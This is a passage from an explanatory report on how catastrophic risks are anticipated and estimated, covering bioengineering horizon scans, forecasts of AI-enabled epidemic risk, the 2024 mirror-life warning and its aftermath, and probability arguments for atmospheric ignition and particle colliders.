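Discussion seems to have changed many minds. Eleven of the final 20 issues, including four of the top five, had ranked outside the top 20 after the first scoring. Kemp and colleagues take this as evidence that deliberation worked, but the scores could have changed without improving. Some of the change may also have come from the absence of 13 of the original scorers.

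The earlier Cambridge scan, which Wintle and colleagues ran with 27 participants from Britain and the United States, gives an idea of how much the result depends on who takes part. They measured first-round agreement with Kendall's W, which is 0 when rankings have nothing in common and 1 when they are identical, and got 0.15. They describe this as substantial agreement, and it was certainly more than chance would produce, but it is low on that scale. Half of the participants in the 2020 scan were new, and its final list was very different from the earlier one.

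### What the Cambridge scans listed and missed

The 2017 scan started with 70 issues and ended with 20, among them human genome editing and gene drives, which are genetic changes designed to spread through a wild population. The 2020 list included cloud labs, the design of new proteins, and drugs that a government might use to make its people more submissive. Most of the 40 entries on the two lists were less alarming, such as edible vaccines, better photosynthesis and pig organs for transplant.

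Some of the first scan's choices soon looked good. Not long after it, the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of two girls with edited genomes. The scan also listed "platform technologies", which let scientists adapt an existing vaccine design to a new disease, but the participants badly misjudged when these would be needed. They placed platforms among the issues that would matter most in more than ten years. By May 2020, less than three years after the scan, many of the candidate vaccines for COVID-19 came from such platforms.

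Neither final list includes mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules used by all known life. Scientists publicly warned about it in 2024. The 2017 participants came fairly close by listing microbes with an altered genetic code, which would be harder for viruses to attack. They warned that such microbes could "grow unchecked in natural ecosystems". They also noted that designers can make these microbes depend on an ingredient found only in the laboratory, so the same technology might make an organism either safer or more dangerous.

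But Wintle and colleagues left out topics they considered too improbable, difficult or distant, such as xenobiology, the attempt to build life with unfamiliar chemistry. They acknowledge that these same qualities can make a topic a good subject for a scan, and suggest a separate exercise for such topics. They also left out the extreme risks posed by small malicious groups, because people in the field already knew about those risks.

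This happened because each participant gave a single score for plausibility, novelty and impact combined, so an issue that might kill millions could rank below a fashionable one if it seemed unlikely or familiar. The organisers of the 2020 scan considered scoring the three separately, but decided that this would burden participants and add little information. That was reasonable for a general survey of bioengineering. In a search for catastrophic dangers, it would be better to score impact separately, so that the worst possibilities get a second look even if most participants doubt them. Kemp and colleagues themselves suggest that a future scan could concentrate on catastrophic risks.

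### How often scans have been right

The best-known check on a horizon scan comes from conservation, where researchers have run an annual global scan since 2009. *Ten Years On* reviews what became of the first scan's 15 topics in the scientific literature and the news. Five, including microplastic pollution and synthetic meat, had widespread effects. Six had moderate effects, one had little effect, and three had not emerged. Kemp and colleagues say the annual scans identified microplastics and cultivated meat about six years before they attracted public attention. They also cite a review that found a long-running Delphi exercise on health care was accurate on 14 of 18 issues.

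Eleven topics out of 15 is a respectable result, but the people who ran the conservation scan also scored it. The count covers only the topics they listed, so it doesn't measure how many important developments they missed. Missing a development is the more serious error when the aim is to prevent a catastrophe. There is also no comparison with a simpler method, such as asking one well-read ecologist for 15 topics.

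The National Academies' *Safeguarding the Bioeconomy* (2020) argues that a "hit rate" is the wrong measure of a scan, because a warning that leads a government to prevent a danger will look like a false alarm. The report suggests asking instead whether the scan led policymakers to consider more issues or options. This is a fair point, but it could also excuse any failure, since the scan's organisers could claim credit for every disaster that didn't happen. Their claim would be more convincing if they could point to a particular decision that someone made because of the warning.

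The experts who advised the National Academies also said that age, qualifications, publications and years of experience do not predict how well someone estimates unknown quantities. People estimate better if their work gives them rapid feedback, as it does for weather forecasters and intensive care doctors, but nobody gets rapid feedback about pandemics that start in laboratories.

### Forecasting AI-enabled epidemics

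A horizon scan produces a list of possible dangers, but the decisions discussed earlier also require probabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 paper *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* tried to estimate them for one such danger. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 "superforecasters" with strong records in forecasting tournaments, how likely people were to cause an epidemic that killed more than 100,000 in 2028. It then asked how their answers would change if large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, gained various abilities.

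The median expert put the chance at 0.3 percent a year, or about 3 percent over a decade if it stayed constant. The estimate rose to 1.5 percent a year, or about 14 percent over a decade, if an AI model could match a top team of virologists on a test about troubleshooting experiments. The superforecasters gave similar answers.

The experts were more optimistic about safeguards. They put the annual risk at 1.25 percent if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus. Their estimate fell to 0.4 percent if AI companies also made their models harder to trick into giving forbidden help and the law required sellers of synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders.

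Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey, so the typical forecast was more than five years too late. A government that had scheduled its safeguards around that forecast would have been unprepared. It would have done better to decide on the safeguards in advance and introduce them when a model passed the test.

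It is less clear what the early arrival implies about the risk itself. Taken literally, the experts' answers meant they should now put the risk at 1.5 percent. But a different panel, questioned by the institute later in 2025, gave a median forecast for a similar event that was still 0.3 percent. The panels may simply have differed, or people may find an ability more frightening when they imagine it in the future than after it has arrived and nothing terrible has happened. The original question also did not isolate the effect of the ability, because anyone told that AI would match the virologists so early might reasonably have expected other dangerous abilities to arrive early too.

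### Why nobody can mark the most important forecasts

Forecasters commonly measure accuracy with the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Lower scores are better. If 2028 passes without the epidemic, a forecast of 0.3 percent scores 0.000009 and a forecast of 1.5 percent scores 0.000225. Both scores are almost perfect, although one forecast is five times the other. Someone who always put the chance at zero would score better than either until the year the epidemic happened.

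Waiting longer does little to show which risk estimate is right. A quiet year is about 1.012 times as likely if the true annual risk is 0.3 percent as it is if the risk is 1.5 percent (0.997 ÷ 0.985). After ten quiet years, the evidence favours the lower figure by only 1.13 to 1. Reaching 20 to 1 would take nearly 250 quiet years, and the risk would not stay constant for that long.

One can test forecasters on many unlikely events at once. If someone gives a 1 percent chance to each of a thousand unrelated events, about ten should happen. This would show whether the person is generally overconfident about rare events, but someone good at predicting coups may not be good at predicting laboratory accidents.

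Discussion does not necessarily resolve disagreements between forecasters either. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) uses forecasts of biological catastrophe from a tournament with 170 participants, half superforecasters and half subject experts. They debated in separate groups and then together, revising their forecasts each time, but the superforecasters and experts still disagreed substantially. The paper treats their estimates as probably the best in the world. That may be true, but the superforecasters earned their reputation on short-term questions.

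### What proxy questions can show

A partial solution is to ask forecasters a question related to the catastrophe that will be answered soon. One such question was when AI would match the virologists. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports on another. In 2025 the nonprofit Active Site ran a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks related to reconstructing a virus. Some had only the internet, and the others also had AI models from that summer. Before the results were in, 77 forecasters predicted how many novices would complete all three core tasks.

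| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

This time the forecasters had overestimated AI. The trial found no significant benefit from it, but so few people succeeded in either group (about five against four) that the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. The virologists made the least accurate forecasts, even though they knew the most about the work. Perhaps they had forgotten how hard it is for beginners, but the groups were small, and Parry and colleagues warn against drawing firm conclusions from one noisy result.

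The forecasters underestimated how soon models would be able to answer questions about experiments, and overestimated how soon novices could use that help to carry them out. These errors are compatible because answering questions about an experiment is different from doing it. But since the errors run in opposite directions, adjusting all expert forecasts of AI risk the same way would not correct them.

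The trial also changed opinions about the risk less than one might expect. Of the 65 forecasters who answered a second survey, 26 lowered their estimate of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. In the first survey, the middle half of the estimates ranged from 0.005 to 1 percent, a factor of 200, but the estimates moved much closer together after the forecasters had seen the result and each other's forecasts.

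The forecasters also said which results from a repeat of the trial with newer models would worry them. If 25 percent of novices succeeded with AI and 5 percent without it, their median estimate of the outbreak risk would be 0.7 percent. If half of the novices succeeded with AI, it would be 1.3 percent. These estimates are useful because the forecasters have said in advance what a result would mean, which makes a bad one harder to dismiss.

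Someone who predicts proxies well may still be wrong about the risk of catastrophe. The 15 people who best predicted the trial gave a median outbreak risk of 0.18 percent, not very different from everyone else's 0.3 percent. An epidemic also depends on whether anyone with the ability wants to cause one, whether an accident happens first, and how quickly health authorities respond. Neither the virology test nor the laboratory trial measured any of these.

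## How was mirror life recognised as dangerous before anyone could make it?

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* about mirror life, which they thought would take at least another decade to make. Some of them had been working towards it with public money. Both Cambridge horizon scans had left mirror life off their final lists.

### What a mirror bacterium would be

Many molecules come in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. Both forms have the same atoms joined in the same order, but you can't turn one so that it lines up exactly with the other. Chemists call this property chirality, or handedness. It matters in biology because molecules often work by fitting together, and a molecule with the wrong handedness fits badly or not at all.

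For most of its molecules, life on Earth uses almost exclusively one of two mirror-image forms. It builds proteins from left-handed amino acids, and DNA and RNA from right-handed components. Nobody knows why. A mirror bacterium would have the opposite form of every such molecule. Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024), in their *Science* article *Confronting risks of mirror life*, expect that it would work as well as its ordinary counterpart if its food was mirror-image or achiral (without handedness). Such an organism could only come from a laboratory, because evolution proceeds in small steps and could not reverse all the molecules at once.

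Unlike mirror organisms, single mirror molecules cannot reproduce, and WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) says that they are not a focus of concern. Chemists made the first mirror protein in 1992, and drug developers like such molecules because the body breaks them down slowly.

### From a funded goal to a warning

In February 2019, about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in northern Virginia to suggest daring projects for the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds basic research in the United States. They settled on mirror bacteria, according to *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026). These bacteria might produce mirror drugs, and building one might teach biologists something about the origin of life. John Glass, who builds synthetic cells at the J. Craig Venter Institute, remembers that everybody there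 thought the idea was "cool".

The NSF then awarded $4 million to a team led by Neal Devaraj and Farren Isaacs (Dillon, 2019, *Researchers 'Handed' $4M to Boot-Up Mirror Cell Synthesis*). According to the award's abstract, reproduced on Grantome, the team wanted to "design, construct, and safely deploy synthetic mirror cells". The project also included work on how to assess the dangers of mirror life, and a sociologist was to lead a bioethics panel.

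The main worry had been in print since 1992, when a letter to *Science* said that mirror life would be immune to attack from normal life, and that people trying to synthesise life "need to consider these matters in detail before getting started" (quoted in Smith 2025, *Opening remarks*). Few people took this up, because mirror organisms seemed far off. By 2019 they were less remote, but specialists in each field could not see this, because chemists did not know how far biologists had got with synthetic cells, and biologists did not know how large the chemists' mirror molecules had become. Glass also recalls that no immunologist or infectious disease specialist was at the workshop.

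People outside the field raised the alarm. Open Philanthropy, a funder now called Coefficient Giving, had been collecting material on catastrophic biological risks since about 2016. In 2019 it began paying Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to study biosecurity questions, including mirror life. Esvelt became worried, and in February 2022 he explained why to David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, hoping Relman would find a mistake. Relman couldn't, and neither could the ecologists, immunologists and microbiologists he consulted.

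From late 2023, a growing group asked experts to refute the hypothesis that mirror cells would threaten human existence. Timothy Hand, an immunologist at the University of Pittsburgh, was unconcerned at first, since mammals can make antibodies against almost any shape. But immune cells must detect an invader before the body makes antibodies, and he found that this detection depends on the handedness of the invader's molecules. John Glass, a synthetic biologist, began to feel ill as he realised that 20 years of his own work might lead to mirror cells.

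The group published its article with a 299-page technical report. Dillon had named five scientists on the NSF project, not counting its advisers on ethics and art. Four of them (Devaraj, Isaacs, Irene Chen and Kate Adamala) signed the article, which recommended that nobody be allowed to pursue the project's original goal.

### Would an immune system notice?

The argument that mirror life is dangerous starts with infection. Experiments show that mirror proteins resist being cut into the fragments that immune cells display to one another, and do not reliably trigger antibodies. A reviewer of a more recent laboratory study, *Evaluation of antibiotic and peptide vaccine strategies for mirror bacterial infections*, reports that mirror-form peptides (short protein chains) produced no detectable immune response, and adds that this was already well known. Mirror drugs have the same property, which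 is one reason companies want them.

The rest is inference. Bacteria constantly enter the body through small injuries in the skin, gut and lungs, and a healthy immune system normally clears them. If it failed to clear mirror bacteria, they might multiply until they killed the host, even without adaptations for causing disease. One strain might also infect a very wide range of species, because animals and plants generally rely on the handedness of molecules to detect bacteria. Jack Szostak, a Nobel laureate who co-chaired the group, predicts in Harvard Magazine's *The Dangers of Mirror Life* (2025) that mirror bacteria would escape immune surveillance completely or almost completely.

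Critics reply that bacteria carry glycans as well as proteins. These complex carbohydrates occur in nature in both left- and right-handed forms, and immune systems can recognise both. Zhu (2025), writing in *Nature*, argues that a whole mirror bacterium might therefore provoke a stronger immune response than a mirror protein alone. The group's own analysis does not rule this out. The American Association of Immunologists notes in its summary that some defences are less sensitive to handedness, including one branch of the complement system, a set of blood proteins that attack microbes. It is also unclear whether the cells that swallow and kill bacteria could do the same to mirror ones (AAI (2025)).

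So there is good evidence that mirror proteins provoke little antibody response, but much less evidence about how a body would respond to an entire mirror cell. Researchers could narrow this gap without building the organism. Participants in a September 2025 National Academies workshop suggested testing an agreed set of mirror components in animals or in organoids, which are miniature organs grown from cells. These tests would not be equivalent to testing a living bacterium, but they could show whether the glycan objection is right.

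### Could it survive in the wild?

Viruses called phages kill enormous numbers of bacteria in nature. Szostak is "absolutely 100 percent sure" that normal phages could not infect mirror bacteria. Nobody has tested this, but it is probably the strongest inference in the argument, because a phage needs its host's machinery to copy its genes, and mirror machinery could not read them. It is less certain that amoebae and other predators would leave mirror bacteria alone. Adamala and colleagues say only that the bacteria "may be resistant" to many of them.

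A mirror bacterium would also need food it could use. Many ordinary bacteria, including *Escherichia coli*, grow well in the laboratory on nutrients that have no handedness, so their mirror versions should too. Adamala and colleagues think that many natural environments, and the insides of animals, contain enough of these nutrients to support growth, and that engineers could widen the organism's diet. But a mirror bacterium that can grow might still not be able to compete with bacteria that can use other nutrients as well.

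Pla-Mauri, Maull and colleagues, in *Ecological constraints to mirror life*, modelled this competition. In their simplest model, ordinary bacteria use up a shared nutrient until there is just enough left for their growth to balance their deaths. If a few mirror bacteria then arrive, their population changes at the rate

r = (f × d) − m

where d is the death rate of the ordinary bacteria, m is that of the mirror bacteria, and f is how well the mirror bacteria feed compared with the ordinary ones. If they feed 60 percent as well, they can spread only if they die at less than 60 percent of the ordinary rate.

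Another version of the model distinguishes food with no handedness from food made by ordinary life. Suppose a tenth of the material from dead cells returns as food without handedness, and mirror bacteria can use the rest half as efficiently as ordinary bacteria. Then f is 0.1 + (0.9 × 0.5) = 0.55. If mirror bacteria cannot use the rest at all, f is only 0.1, and they would have to die at less than a tenth of the rate of ordinary bacteria.

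The outcome therefore depends on how many deaths the mirror bacteria would avoid. If phages and predators caused half of all bacterial deaths and could not kill mirror bacteria, a strain with f = 0.55 would just be able to spread and one with f = 0.1 would die out. Pla-Mauri and colleagues also show that when mirror bacteria die at the same rate as ordinary bacteria, a small population of them always shrinks. This result is reassuring only if the death rates would be equal, which Adamala and colleagues do not accept.

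In the model, however, a large enough release of mirror bacteria could succeed without any survival advantage, because the bacteria would bring a supply of mirror food with them. Antibiotics could also help mirror bacteria by killing the ordinary bacteria that were keeping them out. Competition between microbes would do little to protect the inside of an animal's body, where a working immune system leaves few microbes to compete with an invader.

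If mirror bacteria could infect many species and survive outside them, infected animals would carry them to new places, where the bacteria could evolve and diversify. This part of the argument relies on comparison with invasive species because there are no mirror bacteria to measure. Adamala and colleagues "cannot rule out" lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, and they say a strain with fewer hosts could still do irreversible harm. Andy Ellington, a biotechnologist at the University of Texas at Austin, told Ornes that mirror organisms were about number 382 on his list of threats to humanity, though he also thinks they are worth studying.

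### Could anyone get it back?

Adamala and colleagues considered making mirror bacteria depend on a laboratory ingredient, the safeguard mentioned in the 2017 horizon scan, but rejected it as a solution. The bacteria might evolve to survive without the ingredient, someone might make a mistake, and once a safe version existed, someone else could fairly easily remove the safeguard.

Treatment would also be difficult, because most antibiotics are chiral and act on chiral targets. Nobody can test them on a mirror bacterium, but researchers can test mirror-image antibiotics on ordinary bacteria. The two tests are equivalent because reflecting both the drug and the microbe leaves their interaction unchanged. In the study mentioned above, the mirror-image antibiotics did not work, which implies that the ordinary versions would fail against mirror bacteria. WHO expects that a few existing antibiotics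 would still be useful and that new drugs and vaccines should be possible, at least for people.

The wider environment is a harder problem. The technical report considers releasing mirror phages to kill the bacteria, and concludes that they might reduce the bacterial population but would have "little realistic prospect of averting these large and irreversible harms", as Hanks quotes it in The Debrief. This seems right, whatever one thinks of the earlier steps, because it is hard to imagine how anyone would treat every infected plant and animal in a forest.

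Several of the steps could be wrong, and the group gives no probability for the whole chain. Michael Kay, a biochemist and co-author, said there was not enough information for a definitive estimate (IFLScience's *What Are Mirror Bacteria and Are They a Threat to Humanity*). But the recommendation does not depend on a high probability, because society would give up little by following it. Chemists can make mirror drugs without mirror bacteria. Mirror bacteria therefore come close to meeting Gardiner's condition about gains, which research on dangerous flu viruses often fails.

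### The case against early limits

The most detailed reply comes from Ting Zhu, whose laboratory at Westlake University in China makes mirror molecules. Zhu agrees that a ban on creating anything that could endanger health or the environment "should be uncontroversial". The disagreement is about how soon to restrict research that might eventually make such a creation possible.

Zhu first argues that making mirror organisms is still a very distant prospect. His laboratory needed nearly four years to make a mirror protein fragment of about 470 amino acids, the longest single chain reported at the time. The laboratory had been working on a simplified mirror ribosome, the structure that makes proteins in a cell, since 2016, and was still years from finishing. A bacterium needs hundreds to thousands of components, many of which nobody has characterised, and biologists cannot yet assemble even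 an ordinary self-replicating cell from ready-made biological parts. Members of the *Science* group consider 10 to 30 years plausible, and The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* reports an estimated cost of about half a billion dollars.

Zhu also thinks early limits would hold back useful research. Researchers are already developing dozens of mirror molecules as drug candidates for cancer, infections and other diseases, and a mirror ribosome could make such molecules much faster. Mirror enzymes might break down plastic, and mirror DNA could store data for a long time. Zhu compares a moratorium now to banning alternating current long before anyone electrified a city. He argues that if possibilities this distant justify restrictions, much of chemistry, physics and computer science would need them too.

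The electricity comparison is weak, because a faulty power line does not reproduce and an engineer can switch it off. The worry about where precaution would end is more serious, but the warning rests on specific claims about one kind of organism. Few other technologies can replicate themselves and also give reason to think natural defences would fail against them. Adamala and colleagues also asked for no new restrictions on most work with mirror molecules or ordinary synthetic cells. Their proposals cover some earlier steps, such as making a complete mirror genome, and people who agree that nobody should build a mirror bacterium still disagree about how far towards one research should go.

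### Why the danger was visible so early

The people who wanted to build mirror bacteria were willing to examine their own goal. They knew which technical obstacles were real, and they were hard to dismiss as hostile to the field. Most of the 38 say they were sceptical at first. But they were not a random sample of experts, because Relman began with people he knew, and anyone unconvinced of the danger had less reason to spend a year writing about it. Their change of mind is good evidence that the argument deserves attention, but weaker evidence of what biologists as a whole would conclude.

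The NSF project had money for ethics, but the scientists trying to build mirror life lacked the knowledge of immunity and microbial ecology needed to see what reversed molecules would do outside the laboratory. Specialists from those fields supplied it. It also helped that anyone who knows an organism is reversed can work out from that one property a good deal about how viruses, drugs and immune cells would interact with it. Researchers had no comparably easy way to predict what the altered mousepox virus would do.

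The group also put the burden of proof on anyone claiming that mirror bacteria would be safe. Its members asked experts for reasons to think so, and recommended that nobody make the bacteria unless compelling evidence of safety appeared. This resembles the strong precautionary principle from Wingspread, but applied to a single goal instead of every activity that might do harm. However, the most direct evidence of safety would come from the organism that nobody is supposed to make. If tests on separate molecules can never be convincing enough, the condition amounts to a permanent ban. That may be acceptable for mirror bacteria because their benefits are so limited, but it would be a harsh rule for a useful technology.

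Even so, recognition came later than it seems. The article came thirty-two years after the letter to *Science*, and in the meantime a public agency funded work towards making mirror life. A funder interested in unlikely catastrophes eventually paid someone to check the letter's warning.

### What happened next

In February 2025, after a meeting at Asilomar in California, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless future research convincingly showed that it would not pose severe risks. Two of the *Science* authors reported in Think Global Health that, as far as their team knew, all research aimed at making mirror bacteria had stopped. Conferences followed that year in Paris and Manchester.

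Several US funders have said they will not pay for research aimed at creating mirror life, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*. Britain's main public research funder went less far, adding mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse. By April 2026, the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation had also refused to fund work leading to a mirror microbe, and UNESCO had recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror cells. WHO published its questions and answers in February 2026, and the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board issued a brief on the risks in March. The US ban on funding dangerous gain-of-function research, in force since July, covers mirror organisms.

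*Mirror Image Biology* (2026), the National Academies' proceedings of the September 2025 workshop, reports more uncertainty. It records the views of individual participants, not a consensus. Some said there was too little evidence to assess the threat, and one thought it premature to choose measures for reducing it. The open questions include whether mirror organisms could survive in nature at all, how quickly an immune system would respond to them, and whether predators would eat them.

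These responses are less independent of one another than they appear. The Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a nonprofit that members of the *Science* group helped to found, paid for the workshop. Coefficient Giving is one of the fund's backers. WHO's document relies heavily on the *Science* article. The statements are therefore not all separate assessments of the risk, though this doesn't make the argument wrong.

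Interest was still growing in November 2026. DocCheck's *In Deckung, Spiegelkeim!* (2026) reported that *The Lancet* had included mirror bacteria among the major threats to humanity, alongside obesity and the climate crisis. The same month, *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, 2026) described a possible way to detect mirror life. Adamala and colleagues had called for research on detection in case prevention failed.

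### An unusually easy case

Restraint has required little sacrifice so far. No patient takes and no company sells a drug made by mirror bacteria, and no government believes it needs the bacteria for defence. The few scientists who aimed to create mirror life could give up that goal and continue with related work. This is the early stage that Collingridge described, when control is still easy, but unusually, people already had a fairly clear idea of what they were trying to avoid.

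Few other dangerous fields are like this. Influenza researchers were trying to prepare for a virus that was already killing people, and AI companies have customers and investors. In such fields, the people best placed to recognise a danger may lose their funding or jobs if they announce it. The mirror life case is good evidence that a small group of specialists from different fields can identify a plausible catastrophe years in advance, and other fields could copy the method with few resources. We can learn much less from it about whether people will hold back when they want what the research offers.

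Mirror ribosomes may provide that test. They would probably be useful in medicine, and at least one laboratory has spent a decade trying to make a simplified one. But some scientists think that once mirror ribosomes exist, a mirror cell would be fairly easy to make.

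## Can the chance that an experiment causes a catastrophe be calculated?

The scientists who warned about mirror life gave no overall probability of disaster. Physicists have faced the same kind of question since 1942, with much better-tested theories, so their attempts are a good test of whether anyone can calculate such a probability.

### Igniting the atmosphere

At a meeting in Berkeley in 1942, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic bomb might heat the air enough for nitrogen nuclei to fuse. The energy released would heat more air, and the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe, who headed the theory division at the Los Alamos bomb laboratory, estimated that this was very unlikely. But according to *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024), the physicists could not rule it out because nobody had measured how readily nitrogen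 nuclei fuse. They tested the first bomb in July 1945.

The next year Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out the argument in a secret report. A fire in the air can spread only if fusion produces energy faster than the hot air loses it. In air that hot, nuclei pass energy to electrons, which give it off as X-rays that escape because the atmosphere is transparent to them. The three had no measurements of nitrogen fusion, so they deliberately assumed it happened very easily. Even so, the losses were greater than the gains at every temperature. The ratio of losses to gains, which they called the safety factor, fell to about 1.6 at its lowest, according to the abstract quoted in Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?* Only bombs far larger than any then planned could have heated the air to the temperatures where the factor was that low. Later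 measurements showed that nitrogen fuses less easily than the report had assumed.

This is a strong argument, but it contains no probability. A safety factor of 1.6 means that losses exceed gains by 60 percent if the assumptions are right, but it doesn't measure how likely they are to be wrong. The report acknowledged a "distant probability" that the air might burn in some more complicated way.

In a 1959 magazine article, the novelist Pearl Buck reported that Arthur Compton, a leader of the bomb project, would have stopped the test if the chance of a global catastrophe had been more than three in a million. Compton reportedly told her that the calculated figure was slightly lower. The Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent could not see how anyone had calculated this, so he asked Bethe in 2000. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent (2003) relays Bethe's answer that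 Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large.

### Experiments that nature has already run

Particle colliders raised similar fears. Around 1999, some people worried that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York might destroy the Earth, and others later worried about the more powerful Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, near Geneva. They feared a collision might create a black hole that would swallow the planet. It might also tip empty space into a lower-energy state, a change that would spread outwards at the speed of light, or produce a "strangelet", a hypothetical lump of matter that could turn ordinary nuclei into more of itself.

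Physicists replied that such collisions already happen in nature. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, constantly hit the Earth and other bodies, some with more energy than any collider can produce. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, calculated that more than 3 × 10²² cosmic rays with at least the energy of an LHC collision had struck the Earth since it formed. Each of the LHC's two main detectors was expected to record about 10¹⁷ collisions in its lifetime. The Earth had therefore survived about 100,000 times as many of these collisions as the two detectors were expected to record.

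For the decay of empty space, this reasoning gives an extremely small number. Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, cite an estimate that about 10⁴⁷ comparable collisions have happened close enough for their effects to have reached us. RHIC was expected to produce about 2 × 10¹¹ in ten years, so the chance that one of them would be the first to cause a disaster is at most about

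(2 × 10¹¹) ÷ 10⁴⁷ = 2 × 10⁻³⁶.

The comparison with cosmic rays is less direct for black holes and strangelets. A cosmic ray hits a stationary target, so whatever it creates keeps moving fast and might pass through the Earth. A collider's beams meet head-on, so the products may be slow enough to stay. Ellis and colleagues therefore looked at white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even a fast black hole and have survived for a very long time.

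Strangelets are harder to rule out this way, because the result depends on how they form, how long they last and whether they would survive a fast impact. Jaffe and colleagues admitted that the evidence from the Moon and stars would be irrelevant under odd enough assumptions. They relied mainly on theory, which suggested that a disaster would require four separate conditions, each unlikely.

### How small is small enough?

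Dar, De Rújula and Heinz, in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* (1999), tried to avoid relying on theories of heavy-ion collisions. If cosmic rays made dangerous strangelets in space, some would end up inside stars and destroy them in explosions that would look like supernovae. Astronomers see few supernovae, so dangerous strangelets must be rare. From this they derived an upper limit of 1 in 50 million on the chance of a rapid catastrophe during RHIC's ten years of operation, a limit they called "safe and stringent".

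Kent multiplied that limit by the world's population, then about 6 billion, and got 120 expected deaths. Nobody would have approved RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 members of the public, and Kent argued that a 1 in 50 million chance of killing everyone is at least as bad. Safety regulators make the same calculation for smaller accidents. De Rújula called Kent's multiplication "absurd", but it is hard to see why the method should stop working for larger accidents.

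The figure of 1 in 50 million was an upper limit on the risk from RHIC, and the true risk was zero if current theories were right. Kent therefore did not think that RHIC would kill 120 people on average. He objected to treating the upper limit as sufficient reassurance by itself.

To find a better ceiling, Kent looked at British policy on nuclear waste, which does not accept more than about a one-in-a-million chance per year of killing roughly five people. Applying the same standard to the whole population gives

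0.000001 × 5 ÷ 6,000,000,000 ≈ 10⁻¹⁵ per year.

Counting the future generations who would never live lowers the limit to about 10⁻²². Both limits are extremely strict. An asteroid large enough to threaten human extinction hits the Earth with a probability of about 10⁻⁸ per year, and one could argue that a new risk far below this hardly matters. Kent also acknowledged that physics experiments have benefits, possibly including discoveries that save many lives. People can therefore reasonably reject 10⁻¹⁵, but they need some limit. Physicists had been judging their own results without one. In the first version of their RHIC review, Jaffe and colleagues wrote that a ceiling of about 1 in 10,000 still left "a comfortable margin of error". They removed this after Kent objected, but as Kent understood it, the government had authorised the experiment partly on the basis of the original version. Kent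 advised agreeing on acceptable limits before anyone proposes a particular experiment, and involving experts who have no stake in it.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

Even a tiny calculated risk is reassuring only if the calculation is right. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, showed how much this matters. Let X mean that the catastrophe happens and A that the safety argument is sound. A safety report estimates P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe if its own argument is sound. What people want to know is P(X), the probability of catastrophe overall. The two are related by a standard rule of probability:

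P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not-A) × P(not-A)

Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion. The argument looks solid, so you think there is only a one-in-a-thousand chance that it is flawed, and even then only a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe. Then

P(X) = (0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000001.

The total is about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure of one in a billion, and 99.9 percent of it comes from the possibility of a flaw in the argument. Checking the argument would therefore help much more than further work to reduce the report's figure to one in a trillion, which would make almost no difference to the total.

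A one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious flaw may be optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if they all received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers never get retracted. The mistake may be in the theory, in the way someone applied it to the case, or in the arithmetic. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear bomb made the second kind of mistake in 1954. They expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons, but it reached 15 because they had overlooked reactions in one of the bomb's ingredients, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

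The strangelet argument also had a flaw, which Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out in 2005, when RHIC had already been running for five years. People can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. A flaw in a safety argument does not mean that the experiment is dangerous, and when Tegmark and Bostrom corrected the argument, they found a risk below 10⁻¹² per year, a lower ceiling than before.

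The main difficulty in using the formula is that it requires P(X | not-A), the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails, which nobody has a good way to estimate. If it were one in a billion instead of one in a thousand in the example above, the total would remain about one in a billion. Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea what value to use for the LHC. Their analysis shows that a tiny calculated probability should not be taken at face value, but it doesn't show that colliders are dangerous. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, one of the LHC reviewers, mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk, but nobody can be that confident that a physics argument contains no mistake.

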